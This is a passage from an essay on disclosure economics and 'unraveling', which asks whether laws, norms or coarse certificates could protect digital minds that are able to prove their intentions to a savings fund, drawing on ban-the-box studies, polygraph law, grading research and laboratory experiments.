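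Minds might try to guard against secret disclosure by proving to each other that they had never sent a fund a proof in private, but this would be another voluntary proof about one's own mind. Minds that had kept the norm would gain by giving the proof, and any mind that declined would seem to have broken the norm.

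## The view that law must forbid the use of the information

A custom of discretion fails when a mind can gain more from a proof than other minds can take away, or when it can disclose in secret. A law can set heavier penalties than disapproval and let investigators look for secret disclosures. It is harder to decide which act the law should forbid. Peppet compares rules against asking for information, volunteering it and using it, and in a footnote he adds rules that keep people from having it. He thinks rules against use have the best chance of stopping unraveling but are difficult to enact.

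### Forbidding the question

American law forbids many questions. Peppet lists the Americans with Disabilities Act's ban on employers asking applicants about disabilities, federal regulations against asking about marital status, and state rules against asking about religion or politics. Applicants can still volunteer the information, as Frank's hiring example showed, and Frank concluded that an effective law would "somehow have to prohibit job candidates from volunteering the information".

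Peppet adds that job applicants often put details on their résumés that employers aren't allowed to ask about, probably because they expect the details to help. Unraveling would start this way, but the résumés don't show whether employers marked down applicants who left those details out.

If applicants don't volunteer the fact, employers may guess it from something else. The best evidence comes from "ban the box" policies, which remove the question about criminal records from job application forms and postpone it until late in hiring. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before the policies took effect and some after. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without one. At the companies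 that had to remove the box, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. Agan and Starr favor the explanation that employers used race to guess who had a record and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied the employment of real people by comparing places that adopted ban-the-box policies at different times. They found that the policies lowered the chance that a young, low-skilled black man had a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent, which implies a fall from about 67 in 100 to about 63. An earlier version, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, also reported a fall of 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men.

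The American Prospect's *Ban the Box Paradox* (2016) reported that other groups, college-educated black women and older, low-skilled black men, did better. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, the economists Shoag and Veuger concluded that the policies help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, published a critique of the unfavourable studies. So the effect on employment is in dispute. The callback experiment is harder to dismiss because Agan and Starr controlled what each employer saw, but it covers only young men, in two places, at the first stage of hiring.

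The study also can't show whether applicants with clean records would have said so, since Agan and Starr wrote all the applications. A real applicant could have written that he had no record, but until the employer checked, this would have been little more convincing than any other unsupported claim. A digital mind with a verifiable proof wouldn't have this problem. A ban on asking would therefore hide less about digital minds than about job applicants, and it would leave the fund with less to guess than an employer.

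If a ban kept every proof from the fund, the fund would go back to guessing. Suppose half of the applicants come from a maker whose minds average 0.6, and half from one whose minds average 0.4. The fund offers 0.6 to the first group and 0.4 to the second. A mind of type 0.9 from the second maker gets 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would get if the fund didn't know who had made it. To prevent this, the law would also have to forbid the fund to consider a mind's maker and anything else that reveals the maker.

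### Forbidding the answer

Frank suggests a ban on volunteering information, and banks are subject to one. Peppet explains that American law forbids banks and their examiners to discuss the results of official examinations in public. Without the ban, sound banks would publish their good reports and depositors would move their money to them. Weaker banks that might have recovered with some help would then fail. The ban has to cover favourable reports because publishing them would start this process.

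In the savings example, a ban on proofs would restore terms of 0.5 for everybody. Peppet doubts that such bans can go much beyond banking, where firms are used to heavy regulation and the social harm from unraveling is unusually high. He writes that forbidding people to describe themselves on their résumés would be "bizarre and unconstitutional", because the First Amendment protects their speech. Software may have no such protection, but the company that made it could claim some when it published a proof on the software's behalf.

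Even if a ban on using information can be enforced, those subject to it may use other information as a substitute. Peppet's example is American colleges that promise to admit students without regard to financial need. They don't ask about need or accept applications that mention it. But students who apply early must promise to attend if admitted, so they can't compare aid offers from several colleges, and students who need aid are less likely to apply on those terms. A college can therefore limit its spending on aid, while technically keeping its promise, by admitting a large share of its students from the early round.

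A mind that couldn't legally prove its type might offer to work for a year without pay, or to forfeit a large bond if it stole. Unreliable minds would find these offers expensive to imitate, so the offers would convey some of the same information as the proof, though they would cost the reliable minds more. Peppet argues more generally that when both sides want a fact disclosed and disclosure is easy, the law will have trouble stopping it.

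### Removing the ability to prove

If a mind is known to be incapable of proving anything, its refusal to offer proof reveals nothing. Miller and Gao's *Creating A Subpoena-Proof Diary* (2001) applies a version of this idea to politicians. Asked in 1996 whether she was keeping a diary, Hillary Clinton answered, "Heavens no! It would get subpoenaed." Miller and Gao argued that a law against reading a diary without its author's permission wouldn't solve the problem. If the public knew that a president in trouble had a diary and wouldn't release it, people would assume the worst about its contents, by the same reasoning that eventually leaves no applicant silent. The law would have to forbid the president to release it, which Miller and Gao thought clearly unconstitutional.

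Their answer was to encrypt the diary and throw away the key, so that the author couldn't open it either. She keeps only a puzzle from which a computer can recover the key after a long calculation. The computer starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by some number n after each step. With a starting number of 2 and n = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

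Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16. The puzzle's author uses this shortcut, with two enormous primes in place of 7 and 11, to solve a puzzle with a vast number of squarings. She disguises the key with the answer and destroys the primes. After that everybody, including her, has to do the squarings one at a time, and a thousand computers are no faster than one because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

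The author chooses the number of squarings to suit her plans. Miller and Gao estimate that a diary that must stay shut for eight years would take about four hours to open if she waited thirty years before starting, and nine months if she waited ten, because computers would have improved less in ten years. If computers improve faster than expected, she can add another layer of encryption while she is still in office.

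A mind is harder to seal than a diary, because it has to use its intentions while it works. Timing also matters, because if minds could learn their own types before choosing whether to be sealed, those above the average of the sealed group would stay open, and the group would unravel as silence did. A president avoids this by encrypting each diary entry as she writes it, before anyone has accused her of anything. A rule that makers seal every mind from the start would do the same for minds. The fund would then have to offer 0.5 to all of them, but neither the makers nor the police could find a dangerous mind.

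### Forbidding the use

A rule against use forbids decision-makers to act on information, though it lets the information exist and may even let it circulate. Peppet's examples include the rule that a judge must tell the jury not to hold it against a defendant that he refused to testify, limits on refusing credit because of bankruptcies more than ten years old, and state laws that limit how car rental companies use location data to penalize customers.

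Such a rule can be weak or strong. A weak rule would guarantee silent applicants the terms they would get if nobody could prove anything, but let the fund reward those that offer proofs. A strong rule would forbid the fund to take proofs into account at all. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Rule | Terms for type 0.2 | Terms for type 0.9 | Fund's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
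| None (full unraveling) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Silent applicants must get 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.042 |
| The fund may not use any proof | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

On these figures the weak rule is better than the strong one, because no mind does worse under it and the fund loses half as much. But the weak rule would tempt the fund to cheat, just as a norm against drawing conclusions would.

Many receivers also couldn't afford to follow the weak rule. The insurer in the earlier example spends $800 a year on each careful driver and $1,200 on each of its other drivers, who are equally numerous. If it charged careful drivers $800 and the law held everyone else's premium at $1,000, it would collect an average of $900 per driver but spend an average of $1,000. To protect drivers who refuse the monitor, the law therefore has to forbid the discount too.

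Congress took the strong approach to genetic tests. Peppet explains that the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars insurers from using genetic information, so that people with good results can't set off unraveling.

Its employment provisions, in the U.S. Code, bar employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or treating them differently because of genetic information. They also forbid employers to "request, require, or purchase" it, with six exceptions that include inadvertent requests for family medical history, voluntary health programmes and monitoring for the effects of toxic substances. Information that an employer obtains under an exception still can't count against the employee. Employers may see results from the health programmes and the monitoring only in aggregate, without names. That rule is easier to enforce than a promise to disregard what one has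 seen. But the words "request, require, or purchase" don't obviously cover a good result that an applicant volunteers. The employer may then know the result, and the law relies on the employer not to act on it.

Peppet reports doubts that regulators can fully prevent the use of genetic information.

### The law on lie detectors

The closest legal precedent for a test of a mind's intentions is the U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". Most private employers may not require, request or suggest a test, or "use, accept, refer to, or inquire concerning" its results. They also may not dismiss, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against anyone who declines to take one.

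The word "accept" closes the gap that Frank noticed. An applicant may pay for his own lie detector test and boast about it, but an employer that accepts the result breaks the law. Because the law restricts the employer, it mostly avoids the free-speech problem with a ban on volunteering results. Many privacy laws let people consent to give up their protection, but workers can't sign these rights away except to settle a case they have already brought.

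*Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers several ways employers might evade the ban. Under the version in force in August 2026, an employer may not use a bad reference to punish a worker who resigned to avoid a test, leave a polygraph in an interview room to frighten a suspect, or receive the results of a test given by the police. The Department of Labor has set the maximum civil penalty at $26,262 since January 2025, and workers can sue for the job, promotion or wages they lost.

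The law protects workers much less where it permits tests. Three kinds of private employer may use polygraphs under strict conditions: security firms hiring people for certain protective jobs, drug companies, and any firm investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access to the property. In these cases a refusal can count against the worker. A security firm, for example, may treat a refusal as one reason not to hire someone, as long as it has another genuine reason, such as poor experience.

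Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of exemptions*, an investigating firm needs "additional supporting evidence" before it can punish an employee for refusing the test. But the evidence that entitled the firm to ask for the test can also serve as the supporting evidence. A suspected employee can therefore lose her job partly for refusing, even if the firm has found no new evidence since it asked.

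Governments are exempt when they test their own employees. The other exemptions mostly cover jobs where a dishonest worker could do a lot of harm, so a similar law for digital minds might well exempt the positions where people would most want proof. The savings fund wouldn't qualify for the security exemption, because guarding things isn't its main business. If a human applied to manage the money, the fund could neither ask him to take a lie detector test nor accept his offer to take one. It could give him a written honesty test, because the regulations don't count those as lie detectors.

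The Act protects "employees" and "prospective employees", and a court would be unlikely to apply those words to software. It is also unclear how much the Act shows about how willing legislators are to protect privacy. Scientists have long disputed how well polygraphs detect lies, so some of the support for the ban may have come from distrust of the machine, and legislators might be less willing to ban a test that worked.

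### Laws on neural data

Newer laws deal more directly with the mind. Campaigners for "neurorights", new human rights to protect the brain and mind, usually define mental privacy as control over information about one's mental life. The Neurorights Foundation, the most prominent group, wants companies to keep brain recordings private and delete them on request. It also wants strict regulation of the sale and use of these recordings. Depending on its terms, such regulation could go further than giving people control.

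Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado requires companies to get a person's consent before processing the data, and California lets people tell a business to limit what it does with theirs. These laws mainly give people control over their own data. They help somebody whose headset maker sells her recordings without asking, but unlike the polygraph law, they don't forbid others to accept the results. Somebody with a favourable recording can still consent to show it, which is all that unraveling requires. Both state laws also define neural data as measurements of a nervous system, which a digital mind doesn't have.

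### Who would pay, and who would object

Rules against using the information redistribute from people with good news to people with bad news. If the insurer above has to charge everyone $1,000, each careful driver pays $200 more than she costs and each of the others pays $200 less. In 1980 the economist George Stigler, whom Peppet quotes, described this as a redistribution within a class, and added that such rules make it a little easier to default on loans, shirk at work and "embezzle funds". Embezzlement is the savings fund's only concern. Careful drivers may also leave. If half of them gave up their cars, the insurer would need $1,067 from each remaining driver to break even.

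Peppet calls these rules "inherently paternalistic", because they forbid an exchange that both sides want. Paternalism usually means overriding people's choices for their own good, but here the law would stop a mind of type 0.9 from proving its type for the sake of the other minds that its proof would expose. That is closer to a rule against pollution, and its justification depends on whether the pressure on those other minds is a harm they have a right to avoid.

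A ban on using the information would face strong political opposition. Peppet expects the contest over unraveling to set consumers against one another, whereas earlier privacy campaigns could set consumers against firms. Those with the best traits to prove tend to be "powerful, educated, and affluent", and the firms that want the information would side with them. Privacy advocates and people with something to hide would be on the other side. He thinks legislators will find people with something to hide easy to ignore unless the hidden trait is one that nobody can change, such as race or a gene. The strong American rules against use mostly come from campaigns against discrimination based on such traits, rather than from concern for privacy.

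Intentions don't fit this pattern well. A digital mind didn't choose the intentions its maker gave it, which makes them a little like genes. But a mind's plan to steal mainly threatens other people, and the fund's clients would have good reason to oppose a law that hid it. Makers of reliable minds would oppose the law too, while makers of unreliable ones would support it, which might make the fund suspicious.

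Legislators have sometimes acted before such opposition could form. California, New York and Connecticut restricted location tracking by car rental companies soon after the first complaints, and several states banned compulsory microchip implants for employees before employers had tried them. Congress took more than a decade to pass the genetic law, but still did so before most people could easily get a genetic test. A law about proofs of intention would probably be easiest to pass while few minds can give one, because few makers would yet have good results they wanted to sell.

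## The view that pass-fail certificates can stop disclosure short

A law against using proofs must overcome opposition from everyone who would profit from them. A coarse certificate, which reports only a broad class, may meet less resistance because the fund still learns something and a good mind still gets some credit. Suppose an inspector tests each applicant and reports only whether its type is above 0.5. Every mind that can pass shows the certificate. The fund gives those minds 0.75, the average of the types from 0.5 to 1, and gives everyone else 0.25. Its average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.021, three-quarters of the way to its loss if it knew every type exactly.

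The certificate shows only whether a mind passed. A mind of type 0.6 gets the same certificate as one of type 0.95, and the inspector reports nothing about how either thinks. A mind of type 0.9 that refuses the test on principle gets 0.25, which is better than the 0 it gets when silence unravels completely. But this still breaks the promise that refusing carries no penalty, because silence was worth 0.5 when nobody could prove anything.

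### Whether the classes hold

The best mind that passes has the same grievance as the best mind in a silent pool. A mind of type 1 gets 0.75 and could get 1 by proving its exact type, so it will do so unless an exact proof costs at least 0.25 or can't be had. If the proof costs a smaller amount c, the mind at the threshold t does equally well either way:

t − c = (0.5 + t)/2, which gives t = 0.5 + 2c.

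If an exact proof costs 0.1, minds above 0.7 prove their exact values instead of relying on a pass, and a pass is then worth only 0.6. If exact proofs are free, the whole group of passing minds breaks up.

The group of minds that fail breaks up too. A mind of type 0.49 gets 0.25 but could get nearly twice that by proving its exact type. At a cost of 0.1, every mind between 0.2 and 0.5 buys an exact proof, and silence is worth 0.1, as it would be without the certificate. Only the minds between 0.5 and 0.7 keep their exact types private because of the certificate.

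Moving the bar away from 0.5 increases the largest gain a mind can get from an exact proof. With a bar at b, the best mind that passes gains (1 − b)/2, and the best mind that fails gains almost b/2. Adding classes helps, because no mind is then far above the average of its own class. Ten equal classes prevent exact proofs as long as each proof costs at least 0.05, and fifty do so at a cost of 0.01. As the cost of proof falls, certificates must therefore become finer, which limits a mind's privacy to the width of its class.

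For digital minds, an exact proof may take very little more effort than a pass-fail one. Once somebody can write "this mind's type is above 0.5" as a statement that a computer can test, replacing 0.5 with 0.81 takes no effort. Something else would then have to stop minds with the same certificate from proving their exact types. For example, the only trusted inspector might discard the scores and use a method that nobody else can run.

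### When the fund only says yes or no

An exact proof is worth giving only if the receiver would act on it. The fund in the running example can raise its terms by any amount, however small. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, instead studied receivers that choose from a short list of actions and noted that a high-quality seller may not mind being grouped with worse sellers as long as the buyer buys.

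Suppose the fund can only hire or reject an applicant, and hires when the expected type is at least 0.6. A certificate for types above 0.2 is then enough to get a mind hired, because the types from 0.2 to 1 average 0.6. A mind of type 0.95 already gets the job this way, so it gains nothing from an exact proof, even a free one. Titova and Zhang proved that an arrangement like this, in which each type knows what the receiver will do, is stable if every type does at least as well as it would by revealing itself and the receiver responds as well as it can to what it has learned.

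The fund gains nothing from hiring minds that only just justify the risk on average. It would do better to distrust any claim weaker than "above 0.6", and that arrangement is stable too. Under either arrangement, a mind only has to reveal which side of a line it is on. This is the best case for pass-fail certificates, but it weakens as the fund's decision becomes finer. A fund that offers accounts in five sizes gives minds a reason to prove which of five classes they belong to, and a fund that can entrust a mind with either 70 or 71 percent of the savings gives it a reason to prove that it merits the larger share.

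### Why a coarse grade can tell the fund more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) showed that even a fund with finely graded terms can be better off without exact scores when certification takes the applicant time and trouble. In the paper's model, the certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to minimize the public's error, which it measures in the same way as the fund's loss. The applicant spends the same time and trouble whether the certifier reports a score or just a pass.

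If that cost is 0.4 and types are spread evenly, the results are:

| What the certifier reports | Minds that apply | Terms for silence | Fund's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Top 20% | 0.40 | 0.043 |
| Pass above 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact score above that | Top 60% | 0.20 | 0.011 |

A mind of type 0.7 won't apply for an exact score, because it would keep only 0.3 after the cost, compared with 0.4 if it stayed silent. Under pass-fail grading it joins a class worth 0.75 and keeps 0.35, compared with 0.25 if it stays silent. The fund loses detail about the top fifth of minds but learns something about the next 30 percent, who would otherwise have stayed silent. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the last scheme in the table honors grading. They proved that if certification has a cost, exact grading is never the most informative scheme, and one of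 pass-fail and honors grading always is.

This supports mental privacy less than it first appears to. Coarse grades inform the fund better because they lead more minds to get tested. Each report reveals less, but the pressure to be tested increases. Pass-fail grades also lower the minds' average payoff after costs, from 0.42 with exact scores to 0.30. But if certification costs less than about 0.31, exact scores leave the fund with a smaller error than pass-fail grades do. Honors grading still informs the fund better than exact scores, but at a cost of 0.01 it blurs only the types between 0.01 and 0.02 and reports every better mind exactly.

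Real labels fit the idea that certifiers use coarse grades to attract volunteers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. The five mandatory labels all did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives expected energy costs. Camera review websites also publish finely graded scores, since manufacturers can't stop them from testing a camera.

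Five mandatory labels are a small sample, but the rival explanation, that coarse labels are easier for buyers to understand, fits the same evidence poorly. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on EnergyGuide with stars. In its own tests, the Commission found that consumers learned most from the exact figures. If Harbaugh and Rasmusen are right, a coarse certificate for a digital mind depends on the mind being able to refuse. A fund that already had the mind's file and a way to read it would have no reason to accept only a pass-fail result.

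### Who sets the bar

Minds won't agree on where the bar should be, because each one wants the highest bar it can clear. A mind of type 0.6 gets 0.75 if the bar is at 0.5, 0.8 if at 0.6, and 0.35 if at 0.7. When types are spread evenly, the fund prefers a bar of 0.5 because that minimizes its loss.

A certifier that wants to make money has different preferences. Lizzeri (1999) found in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus. In the savings example, suppose the certifier passes every mind above 0.01. The fund values a pass at 0.505 and silence at 0.005, so a qualifying mind will pay up to 0.5 for the certificate. The difference between passing and failing is 0.5 for any bar, so the certifier earns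 most by selling to nearly everyone. The fund learns almost nothing, since its loss falls only from 0.083 to 0.081. The minds keep their types almost completely private, but they pay the certifier nearly everything they would have earned.

This outcome depends on the fund expecting minds to buy the certificate. If it expects none to, silence is worth 0.5 and the fund can assume that a mind with a certificate only just qualifies, so no mind would pay for one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen set aside such outcomes, but the certifier would have to persuade enough minds to start buying before it could collect its fee.

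A mind that doesn't know its own type might choose its own test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), models sellers who are unsure of an asset's quality and can pay to learn about it. They choose the test and what to disclose in a way that makes silence worth as little as possible, and simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a social planner would raise the standard. A monopoly certifier would too, and it would test fewer sellers, the opposite of what Lizzeri's certifier does. Lizzeri's model differs in that sellers have private information about their quality.

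A pass-fail bar can also discourage makers from improving the minds they make. If every pass earns 0.75, a maker gains nothing by raising a mind from 0.6 to 0.9. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, studied sellers who choose their own quality. They found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. The certifier's best policy there can take many forms, from full disclosure to a noisy report.

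Competition between certifiers threatens coarse grades more directly. Suppose a rival offers a free certificate for types above 0.8. Even if the fund assumes that its holders only just qualify, they get 0.8, more than the 0.75 that an ordinary pass earns. They all switch, which lowers the value of an ordinary pass to 0.65. A third certifier with a bar at 0.7 can then attract the best of the remaining minds. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full disclosure, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which it does. Many certifiers each offer a pass at a different standard, each firm chooses the hardest one it can meet, and together the passes reveal every firm's exact quality.

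Credit ratings show that competition needn't go this far. Several agencies rate the same borrowers, but their ratings are coarse compared with the chances of default they represent. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, attribute the coarseness to agencies maximizing their revenue, and argue that it may also benefit society. In their model, restricting competition is sometimes better and sometimes worse. They also note that ratings become more precise in bad times, which suggests that a certificate can reveal more or less as the economy changes, even if the borrower has agreed to nothing new.

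### What it means to fail

A mind of type 0.49 and a mind of type 0.51 are almost equally reliable, but the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.75, because the first is grouped with the least reliable minds. Several grades would reduce this gap. LEED, which rates the environmental quality of buildings, awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain such tiers by differences in reputation. A builder with a good reputation may not bother with Silver, while one with a poor reputation may welcome it. If makers of digital minds had different reputations, a single bar might suit few of them.

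The certifier can also keep failures secret. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, it reports a failed applicant as "uncertified", the same as one that never applied. Secrecy makes no difference in their model because applicants know in advance whether they will pass. Citing Emmanuel Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out that it can matter when applicants are unsure of their own quality. A mind unsure of its intentions would risk less by applying if failures were secret. But if the test involved any luck, secrecy would also let a mind keep applying until it passed.

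### Schools that blur their grades

A school that grades its students is a closer model for the maker of many minds, because the school cares about how well its students do on average. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (2010), employers know the mix of abilities at each school and rank graduates by expected ability, so a school can't mislead them about its average. But it can choose how clearly its grades separate good students from weak ones.

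In one of their examples, abilities run from 0 to 100 at half of the schools and from 0 to 50 at the other half. Jobs are spread evenly in desirability from 0 to 100. If every school reveals everything, a graduate of ability 50 gets a job of desirability 75, because three-quarters of all graduates are no better, and graduates of the better schools get jobs that average 62.5. If one better school stops releasing grades, employers treat each of its students as having an ability of 50, and they all get jobs of desirability 75. The average rises because job desirability increases faster with ability below 50 than above it, so the school's weaker students gain more than its stronger ones lose.

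The gain from hiding information shrinks as other schools do the same, so not every school should hide everything. Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculated a stable outcome in which the better schools blur their grades just enough that no student's expected ability is above 75. But if abilities run evenly from 0 to 100 at every school, job quality rises in proportion to ability and full disclosure is stable. The savings fund's terms also rise in proportion to type, so a maker's minds would get the same terms on average whether or not it blurred their certificates. The maker would gain from blurring only if terms levelled off for the best minds.

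The best students lose when their school gives employers less information about grades, so they have a reason to show their own, but they often don't. Gottlieb and Smetters (2011), in *Grade Non-Disclosure*, found that a majority of the 15 most selective American business schools had a policy of not showing grades to employers, while no school ranked from 20 to 50 did. Students vote for these policies. At Wharton, about 95 percent voted in favor each year, although the faculty was opposed. Showing a transcript to an employer is legal and takes almost no effort, but students generally don't do it and employers typically don't ask.

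Gottlieb and Smetters explain the votes by comparing the average student with the median one. In an invented example, a class has three students worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so two of them prefer to be treated as average. If the school gives an award that identifies the best student, the other two average only 0.35. The middle student then prefers disclosure, the best student is equally well off either way, and only the weakest still wants to hide the grades. A minimum grade has the opposite effect, because making the weakest students work harder raises the average without changing the median.

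These schools are the best evidence that a coarse category can last when exact proof is easy to give. Ostrovsky and Schwarz report that Stanford's business school had kept its norm for nearly 40 years. But the arithmetic of certificates doesn't explain why the best students keep quiet after the vote. Harvard Business School disciplined students who broke its policy until 2005, and INSEAD was still doing so when Gottlieb and Smetters wrote. Most of the schools also let their best students stand out through honors and awards. A coarse certificate for minds might therefore need the same support from norms or sanctions that silence does. It also helped the business schools that even their average student was attractive to employers.

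Schools without a formal policy have blurred their grades in other ways. By the time of Ostrovsky and Schwarz's article, almost half of undergraduate grades at Harvard were A or A− after years of upward pressure, which often hid the difference between good and great students. MIT recorded pluses and minuses internally but left them off official transcripts. Nearly 40 percent of high schools didn't tell colleges how their students ranked, although some calculated the ranks and gave them when "absolutely necessary". A similar exception would weaken a mind's privacy, because anyone with enough power could still get an exact score that the certifier had kept.

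Demands for finer grades can also lead people to avoid the test. Ostrovsky and Schwarz showed that if schools reveal more than the stable amount, some students and employers will sign contracts before all the grades are in. A student may prefer a decent job now to the risk of a bad transcript later. A mind that faced an exact test might likewise agree to modest terms with the fund before taking the test.

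### Evidence added after the official test

An official certificate can make private proofs less attractive. Quigley and Walther's draft *Inside and outside information* (2017) describes banks that can prove how sound they are, at a small cost, before a regulator publishes the results of a stress test. Without the test, sound banks disclose, and investors take silence as a bad sign. When a fairly precise test is coming, the best banks stay silent because they expect an impressive result. Silence then looks better, so more of the good banks stay silent too, which Quigley and Walther call reverse unraveling. This effect occurs only if banks must decide whether to disclose before they know their results. Quigley and Walther assume they must, because investors may flee before a bank that has failed the test can prepare its evidence.

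A mind that can give its evidence after the official result is in a different position. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who takes a public test and can then run further tests in private and show only the results they like. Its example has three possible terms. Here the fund gives 0 to a mind with less than a one in three chance of being reliable, 2 if the chance is between one in three and two in three, and 3 if it is higher.

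Suppose that 20 minds in 100 are reliable. With an exact official test, those 20 would get terms of 3, and the average across all 100 would be 0.6. If a laxer test passes the 20 reliable minds and 40 others, each of the 60 has a one in three chance of being reliable, so they all get 2 and the average doubles to 1.2. Now suppose that half of all minds, reliable or not, can secretly take one more test, which reveals whether they are reliable. The 10 reliable minds that can take it prove their reliability and get 3. Only 10 of the other 50 minds that passed the laxer test are reliable, so the fund gives those 50 nothing.

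Because extra tests are possible, the minds can now average at most 1.05, by the formula that Dai and colleagues derive for a case of this kind. They lose a quarter of what the lax test gained over full disclosure. Dai and colleagues traced the problem to minds that pass but can still gain from further evidence. If the official test passes only 10 unreliable minds along with the 20 reliable ones, every mind that passes already earns 3 and further evidence is useless. The average across all the minds is then 0.9.

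This result depends on the fund being uncertain how many extra tests a mind can run. If the fund knew that every mind could run exactly one, a mind could run a test that revealed nothing and show the fund the result, proving that it had hidden nothing. Lax official tests would then work as well as before. When the fund is nearly sure of the number, they can still work almost as well. A maker that can copy a digital mind can test as many copies as it likes, so this number would be hard to determine. If the fund thinks any number is possible, one stable outcome is that the official test reveals everything.

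Dai and colleagues took the problem from drug companies, which register some trials in advance and can run others after a drug is approved. The law requires companies to report all the results, but in a study Dai and colleagues cite, only 41 percent of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They also describe how Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A rule that minds must report every private test would run into the same difficulty, and a test on a copy that its maker later deleted might leave no trace.

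## Do people and machines read silence as bad news?

Unraveling needs some receivers to mark silence down, but not all of them. Suppose one savings fund in five is naive and gives every silent applicant 0.5, while the others work out which minds stay silent and set their terms accordingly. Applicants don't know which kind of fund they face. If minds below a threshold t stay silent, silence earns 0.5 from a naive fund and t/2 from any other, which averages 0.1 + 0.4t. Setting this equal to t, as in the earlier cases, gives a threshold of about 0.17. The threshold rises to 0.33 if half of the funds are naive and falls to 0.01 if one in a hundred is.

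Naive receivers therefore protect silent minds roughly in proportion to how many naive receivers there are, and they lose by doing so. When one fund in five is naive, the naive funds give 0.5 to silent minds that average 0.08. Experiments can test how many receivers are naive and whether they stay naive.

### Secret numbers

The most direct test is a laboratory game that Jin, Luca and Martin first reported in 2015 and published in final form in 2021. For each pair of players, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie about it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Everyone played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

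Jin and colleagues began with 212 students at New York University, who switched between the two roles and got no feedback after each round. The 2018 revision of the paper covers 324 people at Harvard, some of whom got feedback. In theory, everyone with a number of 2 or higher reports it.

| Secret number | Share who reported it, New York | Share who reported it, Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 11.0% |
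| 2 | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 88.6% | over 80% |
| 4 or 5 | over 97% | about 95% |

The pool of silent senders unravelled from the top, but the unravelling stopped near the bottom. In New York, the numbers senders withheld averaged 1.58, and receivers' guesses averaged 2.02. A receiver who thought silence meant nothing would have guessed 3, so these receivers were sceptical, but their guesses moved only about two-thirds of the way from 3 to 1.58. Three in five players never guessed 1, the guess that the theory prescribes.

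Senders took advantage of this. Among the Harvard players who got no feedback, the average guess after silence was between 2.2 and 2.3, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues asked players to estimate the average guess, and the senders' estimates were close to the truth. Over 85 percent of senders' decisions were consistent with their own estimates.

Receivers knew that almost nobody reports a 1, but they underestimated how many people report a 2 or a 3, so they thought the silent group was better than it was. Many of the same people had played shrewdly as senders. Receivers may find their task harder because they have to imagine what each kind of sender would have done, while a sender only has to predict one guess.

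Kindness could also explain the high guesses. Some receivers guessed slightly above a low number that the sender had reported, apparently to reward honesty. To test this, Jin and colleagues had some of the Harvard players make one more decision for ten times the money. They played against a computer that copied earlier players, so generosity helped nobody. Receivers still missed the best guess by 14 percent of the scale, about the same as before.

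### What makes receivers more sceptical

Feedback made receivers more skeptical of silence, which money hadn't done. In one version of the Harvard game, 90 players learned the secret number after each round, whether or not the sender had reported it. Their average guess after silence was 1.90, compared with 2.24 among players who got no feedback and kept the same role throughout. The difference is small, but it changes what a sender with a 2 should do. That sender gains by hiding the number if receivers guess 2.24 after silence, but by reporting it if they guess 1.90. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback hardly overestimated silent senders' numbers, and play converged on full disclosure.

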